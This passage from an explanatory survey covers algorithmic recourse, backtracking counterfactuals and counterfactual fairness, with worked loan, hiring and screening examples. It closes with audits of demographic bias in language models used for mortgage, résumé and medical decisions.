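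Nobody knows at the door whether the visitor is infected, so the abduction step infers her background factors twice, once assuming she is infected and once assuming she is not. It then weights the two results by how likely each assumption is given her data. Changing a symptom takes effort and does nothing about the infection, so the improvement that takes the least effort never includes such a change. Improvement-focused recourse therefore recommends changing only causes of the fact being predicted.

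The 2022 paper defends this restriction from the standpoint of both the institution and the applicant. A bank that promises approval to anyone who follows gaming advice commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. If it makes no promise, applicants may go to a lot of trouble for something the next version of the model doesn't reward. The bank could instead make its model ignore features that people can manipulate, but these are often highly predictive, so the model would make more mistakes. König and colleagues add that gaming may be justified when the model's task is itself morally questionable.

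The bank whose model approves everyone with a safety deposit box has the same problem as the hospital, since renting a box doesn't help anyone repay a loan. An overseer could look for such features by comparing the two kinds of recourse. If changing the decision is much easier than changing the fact the model is meant to predict, the overseer could check whether the model rewards something people can fake.

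People who improve also need the model to recognise it. Suppose an action gives a probability p of improvement, and the model's average score after the action is also p. The score is at most 1 for people whom the model approves, and at most the approval threshold t for those it refuses. If q is the share it approves, then

p ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × t, so q ≥ (p − t) / (1 − t).

If people have a 95 percent chance of improvement and the approval threshold is 0.5, at least 90 percent of them get approved. For advice based on a group of similar people, the average score equals the chance of improvement, p, if the model is the best possible one, there are no hidden common causes, and people's new data resemble the data the model was trained on. For advice tailored to one person, the guarantee requires a different model that also uses her data from before she acted.

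König and colleagues compared the three searches in simulations of 200 people. They repeated each simulation ten times and assumed correct causal knowledge throughout. In the programming case, an employer's model predicts skill from causes such as a degree and effects such as activity on the code-sharing website GitHub. The table gives their results for individual advice, where the two causal methods had a target of 95 percent. "Refitted" means they trained a similar model on the same data and checked whether it would approve the same people.

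| Simulated case | Search | People who improved | Approved by a refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Nearest | 41% | 60% |
| | Causal | 49% | 67% |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 99% |
| One feature is an effect | Nearest | 17% | 67% |
| | Causal | 23% | 73% |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% |
| Programming skill | Nearest | 0% | 76% |
| | Causal | 0% | 66% |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% |
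| Covid screening | Nearest | 0% | 100% |
| | Causal | 0% | 99% |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% |

In the programming case, both the nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only that applicants polish their GitHub profiles. The original model then approved all of them, but none had become qualified. When every feature is a cause of being qualified, gaming is impossible, but fewer than half of the people who followed either method became qualified, because both methods move people just across a boundary where the chance of being qualified is about 50 percent.

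Advice to game the model sometimes kept working after a refit. In the Covid case it worked almost as well as before, so an institution that looked only at approval rates would have seen nothing wrong. Gaming also had a much lower recourse cost. In the programming case, the cost was 0.11 for causal recourse and 11.23 for improvement-focused recourse, though the size of this gap reflects the costs that the researchers assigned to a degree and to an extra contribution on GitHub.

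### Advice that stops working after retraining

The refitted models in those tests learned from the original data. In practice, an employer that retrains its model will include data from people who have followed its advice. König and colleagues study this in the 2025 paper, again using job applicants. If the employer tells rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, some will use tools that automatically generate daily contributions. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the retrained model gives it less weight or none and still rejects applicants who followed the advice.

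The paper calls recourse performatively valid if this does not happen. More exactly, the best model for the updated data must approve everyone whom the original model would approve, whatever share of the data comes from people who acted on advice. Assuming no hidden common causes, König and colleagues prove that only two things can make recourse invalid:

- The advice changes effects of the fact, as GitHub activity is an effect of skill.
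- The choice of whom to advise, or what to advise, depends on such effects.

They illustrate the danger of acting on effects rather than causes with a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. A model predicts whether this is safe from the patient's long-term risk score and a quick examination of their mood that day. If refused patients learn to give different answers in the examination, it becomes less informative, and the retrained model relies more on the long-term score. Everyone with an unfavourable long-term score who followed the advice to change their answers is then refused again.

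Advice can also fail when it recommends changing a real cause. In another example from the paper, half of all job applicants have a degree. Applicants also differ in autonomy, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and hidden from the employer. A degree helps, because applicants who have one are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, while the others need autonomy above 0.55. All applicants are active on GitHub except unqualified ones without a degree. The model approves anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50 percent, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

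These rejected people all have autonomy below 0.55. If they get degrees, only the 18 percent with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. Among people who had a degree from the start, 55 percent are qualified. Once people who followed the advice make up a fifth of the degree-holders in the data, the share of degree-holders who are qualified falls to about 48 percent. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

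With a target of 50 percent, only the individual version of improvement-focused recourse would avoid this mistake. It would put each rejected person's chance of becoming qualified through a degree at 18 percent, so it would not recommend one. The version that averages over similar people would recommend a degree. Because a degree affects every recorded feature, none is left for grouping people, and the average covers the whole population, for which the chance is 55 percent.

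König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes is safe if either of two further conditions holds. The first is that the hidden factors are drawn afresh each time, as the weather is in the psychiatric case. The second is that the hidden factors stay the same and a person's data are as informative about them after the action as before. The data remain equally informative in linear equations with added noise, like the savings equation, and in some equations where the noise multiplies the rest.

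König and colleagues tested five kinds of simulated equations and a college admissions case fitted to real data, each with one cause and one effect. They made the effect easier to change than the cause, so nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse always recommended changing the effect. They then retrained the model on data in which one third of the people had followed the advice. In five of the six cases, the share of these people whom the model approved fell by 79 to 98 percentage points. In the sixth, it fell by 1 to 16 points. With improvement-focused recourse, it did not fall in any case, even where the equations met neither of the further conditions. The researchers advise institutions to recommend only actions that can improve a person's qualification.

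A lender could also anticipate people's responses when it trains the model. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse a lender whose model adds up weighted features. People take whatever action raises their score most after subtracting its cost, and a causal model determines how the action affects their other features and their true ability to repay. If costs grow with the square of the effort and each feature has its own price, the effort that people put into a feature is

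(κ / 2) × (total effect of the feature on the score) / (price of the feature),

where κ measures how strongly people respond. In the loan example, the total effect of a dollar of salary is 2.5. A lender that ignored the link between salary and savings would use 1, and would underestimate how much its applicants will work on their salaries.

Finding the best model under these responses is difficult, because a search can get stuck at a solution that is not the best overall. Avasarala and colleagues look instead for a stable model, which is one that the lender would get back if it retrained on data from people who had responded to it. The lender trains a model, lets people respond, retrains, and repeats. They prove that this process settles down, given enough data, if

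κ < γ / (β × Λ),

where γ and β describe the shape of the function that measures the model's errors. The quantity Λ is larger when causal effects are stronger and smaller when actions cost more. Under this condition and one further assumption about the error function, the stable model is also close to the best one, and the gap shrinks in proportion to κ.

The proven condition was extremely strict, covering values of κ only up to about 0.00000001 on both the seven-feature loan case and the records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. In practice, retraining also converged under far stronger responses. On the Taiwan data it converged for every value the researchers tried, but on the loan data it did not converge when κ was 5, 10 or 15.

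Models that accounted for people's responses also did better than a model trained without regard to them, and their advantage grew with κ. This result supports planning for responses, but it does not isolate the benefit of causal advice over advice copied from nearest counterfactuals. Another experiment gives more direct evidence about causal links. When Avasarala and colleagues prevented people from changing their savings directly, savings still changed substantially because people changed other features that affect savings.

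### Do banks know enough to give causal advice?

Hardly any bank has a correct set of equations for its customers' finances. Karimi and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it relies on the true causal model, and the later proof about model A and model B shows that no amount of data would remove this difficulty. Improvement-focused recourse requires still more knowledge, because its causal model must include the fact being predicted as well as the features. Loan repayment is on record, but other facts may be hard to define, such as whether someone is a good employee.

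Every causal method here needs at least a correct graph and no hidden common causes. Advice tailored to one person also needs either the equations or an assumption about their form, such as that the noise is additive and normally distributed. König and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of hidden causes is difficult to test. More recent work still relies on assumptions. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) encodes them in a causal diagram, and *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the graph itself.

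Some useful advice requires much less than a full causal model. A hospital can avoid recommending cough drops if it knows only that coughing does not cause infection. An employer can tell that automatic contributions to GitHub do not make anyone a better programmer. Savings are a harder case. They may help a customer through a bad month, which would make them a cause of repayment, but they may also be a sign that the customer is careful with money. If they are mostly a sign, $5,000 from the applicant's family would get her the loan without making her much more likely to repay it.

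Karimi and colleagues reply that this objection applies to anyone who recommends actions in the real world, including those who use nearest counterfactuals. The loan example supports their reply. If the applicant saves 30 percent of any extra pay, she needs a salary of $85,000. At 20 percent she needs $87,500, and at 10 percent about $91,667. If she saves none of it, she needs $100,000, which is the figure in the bank's statement. A bank that gives this figure as advice is therefore making the causal assumption that a raise would add nothing to her savings.

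## Backtracking counterfactuals

Causal recourse involves reasoning from an action to its effects. Someone investigating a decision may instead want to reason backward, from a decision the model did not make to the circumstances that would have led to it.

Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, give the example of a factory in which one stop signal halts two production lines. Suppose the signal came and both lines stopped. Would line B have kept running if line A had? The answer again depends on whether one breaks a law or changes the background. If the signal still came, line A must have broken the rule that it stops when signalled, and line B would have stopped as before. If the rule still held, line A could have kept running only if no signal came, so line B would have kept running too. An engineer who plans to override the stop on line A should assume that the signal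 still came and line A broke the rule, while an investigator who wants to know how line A could have been running that day should assume that the rule held.

### Why Lewis and Pearl break a law

David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, discusses two men, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel yesterday, and Jack would help him. Lewis thinks either answer can be right in a suitable context, but people soon return to the one that keeps the quarrel. When they imagine a different present, they usually feel free to rely on everything they know about the past.

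Keeping the past fixed also supports Lewis's theory of causation, in which a chain of counterfactual dependence links a cause to its effect. If yesterday's quarrel depended on whether Jim asks for help today, the theory might count today's events as causes of yesterday's. Under Lewis's standard reading, the past stays the same but does not have its usual effect.

Pearl objected to these small miracles but made the same choice. He considered an intervention to be the smallest change to the model that makes the supposition true. Interventions suit questions about actions because a person who overrides a machine actually disconnects the machine from its usual cause.

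### When people keep the laws

Diagnosis means reasoning from effects to causes. A doctor who asks what would have had to be different for a patient to have no fever is looking for a cause, such as an infection, not a miracle that lowers the temperature directly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues quote Woodward's view that backtracking is appropriate for questions about how the past would have had to differ, while questions about whether one thing causes another need non-backtracking counterfactuals.

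Von Kügelgen and colleagues also cite the philosopher Julian Reiss, who holds that historians backtrack. Historians try to change as little of history as possible and consider only background conditions that were likely at the time. The smallest change may still break a rule. Suppose a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two riflemen fire. If one rifleman had not fired, either he would have disobeyed or the order would never have come. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a historian could choose either, depending on which departs less from what is known about the people involved.

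Other philosophers dispute Lewis's preference for a fixed past. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, offers an analysis that allows conditionals about earlier and later times together. For example, if Adlai Stevenson had been US president in 1953, he would have won the 1952 election, and perhaps the Vietnam war would not have escalated in the 1960s. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues from the physics of irreversible processes that Lewis's analysis fails to make the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases. That weakens one argument for breaking laws rather than changing the past, but it does not show that a bank should backtrack when it advises an applicant.

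### How the semantics works

Many different backgrounds could have produced the supposed change, so backtracking needs a way to weigh them against each other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore add a distribution called the backtracking conditional, written P_B(u\* | u). For each possible actual background u, it gives the probability of each alternative background u\*. A common choice favours alternatives close to the actual background:

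P_B(u\* | u) is proportional to exp(−distance(u\*, u)).

The distance can let some background factors move more freely than others. At the opposite extreme, one can ignore what actually happened and draw u\* from the general population. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Give each pair of backgrounds the weight P(u) × P_B(u\* | u). Keep only the pairs in which u produces the facts and u\* produces the supposed change (cross-world abduction).
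2. For each u\*, add up the weights over every u that remains (marginalisation).
3. Run the unchanged equations on each u\* to see what else would have been different (prediction).

To explain a model's decision by backtracking, one supposes the model had made the other decision and looks for the feature values that would most probably have come with it. Sometimes no such values exist. In the factory example, an intervention can always produce the combination of line A running and line B stopped, but no background conditions do, so a backtracking question that supposes this combination has no answer.

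### The loan example

The following calculation is not from von Kügelgen and colleagues, but it applies their method to the loan applicant. She has two background factors. One is whatever determines her salary, which the causal model does not explain, and the other is her personal factor of $2,500. Let a be the change in her salary's background, in dollars of salary, and b the change in her personal factor. Her score becomes

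(75,000 + a) + 5 × [0.3 × (75,000 + a) + 2,500 + b] = 200,000 + 2.5a + 5b.

For the model to approve her, 2.5a + 5b must be at least 25,000. Suppose the backtracking conditional is bell-shaped and lets both factors vary equally. The most probable alternative then has the smallest a² + b². As with the nearest counterfactual, the shortest route meets the boundary at a right angle, so a and b are in the ratio 2.5 to 5, and b = 2a. Substituting gives 12.5a = 25,000, so a is $2,000 and b is $4,000.

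Her salary would have been $77,000, and her savings 0.3 × 77,000 + 6,500 = $29,600. Her score would have been 77,000 + 148,000 = $225,000, exactly on the boundary.

The bank could phrase the backtracking counterfactual as "For us to have approved you, your salary would have to have been about $77,000 and your savings about $29,600," and the interventional one as "If you got a raise to $85,000, your savings would grow to $28,000 and we would approve you." Lewis noticed that the words "would have to have been" tend to mark backtracking, so careful wording may help a reader tell the two kinds of counterfactual apart.

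### Computing backtracking explanations

Nobody can write out the equations by hand for photographs or data with dozens of features. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeepBC, a method that starts from a known causal graph and trains a neural network for each equation. The networks can also run in reverse, at least approximately, to recover the background factors from the data. DeepBC then looks for the changes in the background factors that make the supposition true with the smallest weighted sum of squares. It replaces the networks with a linear approximation, solves that exactly, and repeats from the new point, usually about five times. A second version returns a range of probable alternatives instead of one.

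One test of DeepBC used images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause greater brightness. To show what a digit would have looked like if it had been brighter, DeepBC made it both brighter and thicker. An intervention changed only the brightness and produced bright, thin digits unlike those in the data. For a thicker digit, both approaches gave the same result, because thickness has no cause in the model except its own background factor.

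They also used celebrity photographs, with age, gender, beard and baldness as attributes. For 500 suppositions about these attributes, they measured the average change in the attributes, the average change in the background factors, and how implausible the resulting attributes were. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Change in attributes | Change in background | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
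| Non-causal search over attributes | 0.879 | 1.080 | 0.984 |
| Non-causal search over images | 0.720 | 0.887 | 0.153 |
| Intervention | 0.345 | 0.314 | 0.374 |
| DeepBC | 0.451 | 0.310 | 0.301 |
| DeepBC with a wrong causal graph | 0.545 | 0.400 | 0.311 |

DeepBC has the lowest score for background change, which is close to what it was designed to minimise, but its lead over intervention is tiny. Squaring the changes widens the lead, to 0.498 against 0.674. But DeepBC with the wrong graph scores 0.504 on that measure, so it would be hard to detect the error from the score. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check counterfactuals like these against the truth.

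These experiments also explain attributes of the world, such as why someone has a beard, and not a classifier's decision. To explain a decision, one adds the decision to the causal model as an effect of the features. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, do this with a method called BRACE, which minimises

distance(x, x\*) + λ × distance(u, u\*)

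among inputs x\* that get the other decision. If λ is zero, the background does not matter and the result is the nearest counterfactual. As λ grows, the result approaches that of DeepBC. The equations must be known and reversible, so that each set of features corresponds to exactly one background.

They tested BRACE on the German credit data, with a simple decision model and linear causal equations. One applicant, a 24-year-old woman, wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months, and the model classed her as high-risk. The last column shows the loan amount divided by the number of months.

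| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Nearest counterfactual | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Causal recourse | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

Fatemi and colleagues consider BRACE's answers more practical than those from the nearest counterfactual and causal recourse because BRACE's raise the monthly repayment less. DeepBC's answer would be even better by that standard, but they reject it because it changes every feature that was allowed to change. They report results for only two applicants, and the other applicant's results follow a similar pattern, so the comparison illustrates the methods but does not show which one helps people more.

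They also prove that, with linear equations and a linear model, some value of λ gives a result at least as close to the applicant's data as causal recourse does, for the same change in background. In the proof, every changed feature counts toward the distance for causal recourse, whereas Karimi and colleagues had counted only the changes that people make themselves. The theorem therefore does not show that BRACE's results take less effort to achieve.

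### The choice of similarity

The main objection to backtracking is that its answer depends on how one measures similarity between backgrounds. Repeating the loan calculation with different weights gives the following results, all exactly on the decision boundary.

| How freely the salary background can move | Salary | Personal factor | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $75,000 | $7,500 | $30,000 |
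| As freely as the personal factor | $77,000 | $6,500 | $29,600 |
| Twice as freely | $80,000 | $5,000 | $29,000 |
| Four times as freely | $83,000 | $3,500 | $28,400 |
| Only the salary background can move | $85,000 | $2,500 | $28,000 |

The top and bottom rows match the results of intervening on savings alone and on salary alone. Fatemi and colleagues prove more generally that, when the equations are reversible, the interventional answer for any supposition is one of the possible backtracking answers.

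Nearest counterfactuals also depend on a chosen distance, but they compare features one can observe. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, point out that data may show which backgrounds are common, but generally not which alternative background belongs with a given actual one. To test how much this matters, Liu and colleagues made a bell-shaped backtracking conditional favour close backgrounds more strongly. In one small example, the distance between actual and alternative backgrounds fell from 2.57 to 0.15. They propose choosing the alternative that requires the least total movement, including when the facts fit several possible backgrounds, but call this a modelling choice too.

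De Aguas and Jullum also think that unrestricted backtracking allows too much to change, including factors irrelevant to the question. They want the analyst to state which background factors can change and hold the others fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) similarly describes a gradual transition from allowing backtracking to forbidding it, depending on which variables are fixed.

De Aguas and Jullum tested their restriction on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For 200 people with an unfavourable prediction, they calculated the chance that an alternative background would produce a favourable one. When the alternatives did not have to resemble the actual background, the average chance was 7.6 percent if only the education background could change and 8.9 percent if every background factor could. With a strong preference for similar backgrounds,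 these figures fell to 3.2 and 5.1 percent. In this test, the preference for similarity affected the chance more than the choice of which factors could change.

A feature can change even when its own background factor is held fixed. When only the background factor for education could change, working hours still rose in about 77 percent of the successful alternatives, because education affects hours in the causal model.

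Von Kügelgen and colleagues reply that every counterfactual requires a judgment about how the change came about, and that the backtracking conditional makes this judgment explicit. Interventional counterfactuals always assume a broken law without stating it. This is a good reason to publish the weights along with the explanation, but it does not help a bank choose between $77,000 and $83,000.

### Backtracking and advice

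The other objection is that a backtracking explanation does not show the applicant what to do. If she reads the bank's sentence and then gets a $2,000 raise, her savings rise only to $25,600. Her score is then $205,000, and the model rejects her application again. She would also need $4,000 from another source, such as her family. The sentence omits this because it describes a past in which she already had the money.

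Von Kügelgen and colleagues largely accept this objection. They recommend interventions for advising people what to do, and propose backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision. De Aguas and Jullum give conditions under which one can restate a backtracking explanation as changes to the features themselves. The restated explanation becomes advice only if the person can make all the changes together and they would have the desired effect.

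Backtracking counterfactuals require less causal knowledge than interventional ones. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking answers depend only on which background produces which outcome, not on the causal steps in between. Suppose that line B in the factory stops because line A has stopped, rather than in direct response to the signal. The backtracking answer is unchanged, since without a signal both lines keep running. But an engineer who overrides the stop on line A would now keep line B running too, so the engineer needs to know how the lines are wired, while the investigator does not. Kladny and colleagues note that even the link between backgrounds and outcomes generally cannot be learned from observational data without further assumptions.

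## Unfair treatment that an input edit does not reveal

An overseer who suspects discrimination can change an applicant's sex or ethnic group and run the model again only if the form records that attribute. If it doesn't, the model can still treat groups differently through features that depend on group membership.

### The postcode example

The following example is fictional. A bank's model calculates

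score = income in thousands of dollars + 20 for a favoured postcode

and approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant earns $45,000 and lives outside the favoured postcodes, so she scores 45. The bank writes to her, "Had your income been $60,000, we would have approved you." A reviewer can rerun the model and confirm this.

Everyone belongs to group 0 or group 1, and the applicant is in group 0. Group is not an input, so editing it changes nothing, and the reviewer may conclude that it had no bearing on the refusal. But suppose group affects where people live, and a person has a favoured postcode if

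0.5 × group + u ≥ 0.7,

where u is a background factor that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The three steps used for causal recourse show what would probably have happened had she been in group 1:

1. She is in group 0 and has no favoured postcode, so her u is below 0.7. It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.7.
2. Set her group to 1 and keep her u.
3. She now has a favoured postcode if u is at least 0.2. The chance of this is (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 5/7, or about 71 percent.

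A favoured postcode would have raised her score to 65 and given her a 5/7 chance of approval. The bank's letter is true, but it doesn't indicate this to the reviewer. A search that could change postcodes might also report that she would have got the loan in a favoured one. That would show the reviewer that postcode matters, but not that 80 percent of group 1 live in favoured postcodes, compared with only 30 percent of group 0.

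The 5/7 figure assumes that her income would have been the same in group 1. If it had been below $40,000, a favoured postcode would not have been enough. The figure also assumes that u has the same distribution in both groups, so that the difference in postcodes is entirely an effect of group.

The exact equation matters less. If the bank knew only the shares of 80 and 30 percent, and that group caused the difference, it could still conclude that at least 50 percent of people would have a favoured postcode in group 1 but not in group 0. These people are all among the 70 percent who would lack one in group 0, so the applicant's chance would be at least 50/70, or 5/7 again.

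### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a model counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had she belonged to a different group, counting the effects of that change on her other features. For a person with features x and group a, this means that

P(prediction = y after setting group to a, given x and a) = P(prediction = y after setting group to a′, given x and a)

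for every prediction y and every other group a′. The bank's model fails this test, because the applicant's chance of approval is 0 on the left and 5/7 on the right.

A model is sure to pass if it uses only features that group does not affect. The bank in the example could score income alone. Leaving group out of the inputs isn't enough, and Kusner and colleagues show that it can even make a model unfair. In their example, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. A model that uses only the car's colour charges this group more. If the relationships are linear, adding race as an input solves the problem, because the model can then subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, leaving a measure of aggression.

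Editing race while keeping the car's colour fixed leads to the wrong conclusion about both models. The colour-only model looks fair because its price stays the same. The fair model looks unfair because it now attributes a different share of the driver's preference for red to aggression, which changes the price.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness can be too strict. If sex affects how many years of experience people have, an employer that scores applicants on experience will usually violate counterfactual fairness, even if the job requires experience. Path-specific variants therefore allow a person's group to affect the decision through some features but not others.

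Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, apply this idea to language models, AI systems that read and write text, when they score résumés. They divide the effect of sex or race on a score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature that the model does not see or should not use. Here the proxies are a person's name and state of residence, and the qualifications are education and experience. The researchers find the direct effect of sex by estimating how women's average score would change if they were men but kept their current qualifications, names and states of residence.

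The researchers generated 60,884 résumés to match US population statistics and ran 120 tests on models that read text or images. In 53 tests, qualifications and proxies both had an effect. In 6, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so a comparison of total effects would have shown no problem.

They also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumé did not state the attribute, and suggest that the models inferred it from clues such as names. This is puzzling because their definitions count an effect that passes through a name as indirect. One possible cause is that they merged categories of features with many values before estimating the effects, so the estimates may not account for all the information in a name.

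Yu and colleagues acknowledge that which paths are acceptable depends on the law and the setting. A mortgage lender might defend using postcodes as a guide to a house's value, while a regulator might see them as a proxy for race.

### Unequal effort after a refusal

A model can be counterfactually fair and still require larger changes from refused applicants in one group. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that approves everyone with an above-average income. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in the second are spread twice as widely. If a refused applicant from the first group had belonged to the second, her income would have been twice as far below the threshold. The bank would still have refused her, so its decision is counterfactually fair, but she would have needed twice the raise to be approved.

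The paper compares three definitions of fair recourse:

- By distance: refused people in each group are equally far from the decision boundary on average. This definition comes from earlier work and ignores how features affect each other.
- By group cost: causal recourse costs each group the same on average.
- By individual cost: causal recourse would cost each person the same had she belonged to another group.

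Neither group definition guarantees individual fairness, because people who would be better off in the other group can balance out those who would be worse off.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues applied these definitions to the Adult dataset, a standard set of more than 45,000 US census records. Their model did not take sex, age or nationality as inputs. For 80 people with unfavourable predictions, they calculated the cost of recourse for each person and for seven versions of that person with other combinations of the three attributes. The cost differed between a person and these versions by 24.32 on average and by up to 61.53.

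The largest difference was for an older woman of non-US nationality who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The lowest-cost way for her to get a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. The causal model predicts that if she had been an older American man, she would also have had more education, a private-sector job and a working week of about 36 hours. That version of her could get a favourable prediction with a professional degree and a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5. These numbers depend heavily on the scale, on which one extra hour a week costs 1 and a professional degree only about 5 or 6. But the degree and private-sector job must have failed for the woman as she actually was, because the search chose the lowest-cost action that worked.

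A model that uses only features unaffected by the protected attribute guarantees individually fair recourse, provided the same actions are open to a person and take the same effort whichever group she is in. In the researchers' simulations, this restriction cut accuracy from 86–91 percent to 58–67 percent. The researchers also consider leaving the model unchanged and subsidising low earners in the disadvantaged group to bring them closer to the threshold.

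### Whether race and sex can be causes

All these definitions assume that a person could have belonged to another group. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects the usual method of detecting discrimination, which treats race like a medical treatment that one could give to one of two otherwise identical people. The paper argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it. Deciding whether the bank discriminates requires two things that the 5/7 figure does not provide: an account of the social practices that make the groups what they are, and a moral theory of how a bank should treat people given those practices.

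In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask what one changes when one supposes that an applicant had been of another race. Sceptics about race think that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and power relations create racial categories, so one could not switch a person's race while leaving her social position alone. The remaining view is that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated.

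Their description of counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same is not quite right, since the definition lets any feature that race affects change along with it. But a version of the objection remains, because in a segregated city, living in certain neighbourhoods may be part of what it means to belong to a racial group. The postcode equation would then treat race and neighbourhood as cause and effect, although they are not fully separate. Path-specific methods have the same difficulty because, as Phenomenal World (2019) points out, they still switch race on and off at the top of a causal diagram. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) adds that these methods assume the diagram is known.

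A common reply is that one can change how a decision-maker perceives a person's race, for example by changing only the name on a file. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people disagree about what they are perceiving. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race amounts to discrimination. Another reply is that race is a bundle of features, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, that one can vary separately.

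These replies are enough to make an experiment on a model well defined. Replacing a name or a postcode in the input is a clear intervention, whatever race is. But the experiment alone does not establish whether the model's response is unfair, or whether it would respond in the same way to other signs of the same group. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask anyone who uses such counterfactuals to state what they take race to be, what they hold fixed, and why.

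### Audits of language models

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the postcode example. They took real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and made a second version of each, with the same finances but from a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The models saw each neighbourhood's relative income and minority share, but not the applicant's race.

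Across 8,373 pairs, three of four small open models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions on both versions. But when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons, which would have left the applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Instructions to avoid bias did not consistently narrow the gaps, and sometimes widened them.

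Other audits compare stating a person's group with hinting at it. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice in which race and sex should not matter. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a statement, a first name, an earlier conversation, or African American dialect.

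In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An audit that used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for sex. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3 percent of the prompts that stated the user was Black, but for only 9.7 percent of those written in dialect.

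A model can also respond to a proxy without inferring the group. OLMo2-7B never identified dialect speakers as Black, but its answers showed larger racial gaps in response to dialect than any other model's. Tonneau and colleagues note that dialect also changes the text's complexity, which independently predicted the models' answers. The bank's model similarly responds to postcodes without information about group.

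Hints about a person's group do not always affect a model more than explicit labels do. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model text in dialect. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) expected names to reveal differences that explicit labels hid, but found none. Their larger study gave 17 models medical cases that either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Any differences in pain ratings are small at most, but the data on opioid prescriptions are less precise.

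Changing only the name on a résumé may be too narrow a test for unfair treatment. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models estimated salaries 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. A follow-up with 300 résumés varied the wording separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

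Removing names from résumés does not reliably hide a person's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that nine open models identified the intended ethnic or cultural group for about 76 percent of résumés without identifying details. Training can also miss some cues. The method in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps words such as "he" and "she" but leaves names and subtler cues unchanged.

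Recent audits that vary names have mostly found little or no bias against minorities. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on paired résumés. Every model released since 2024 either showed no gap or favoured Black applicants by up to 3 percentage points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of its 36 planned comparisons across five current models showed a significant difference after correction.

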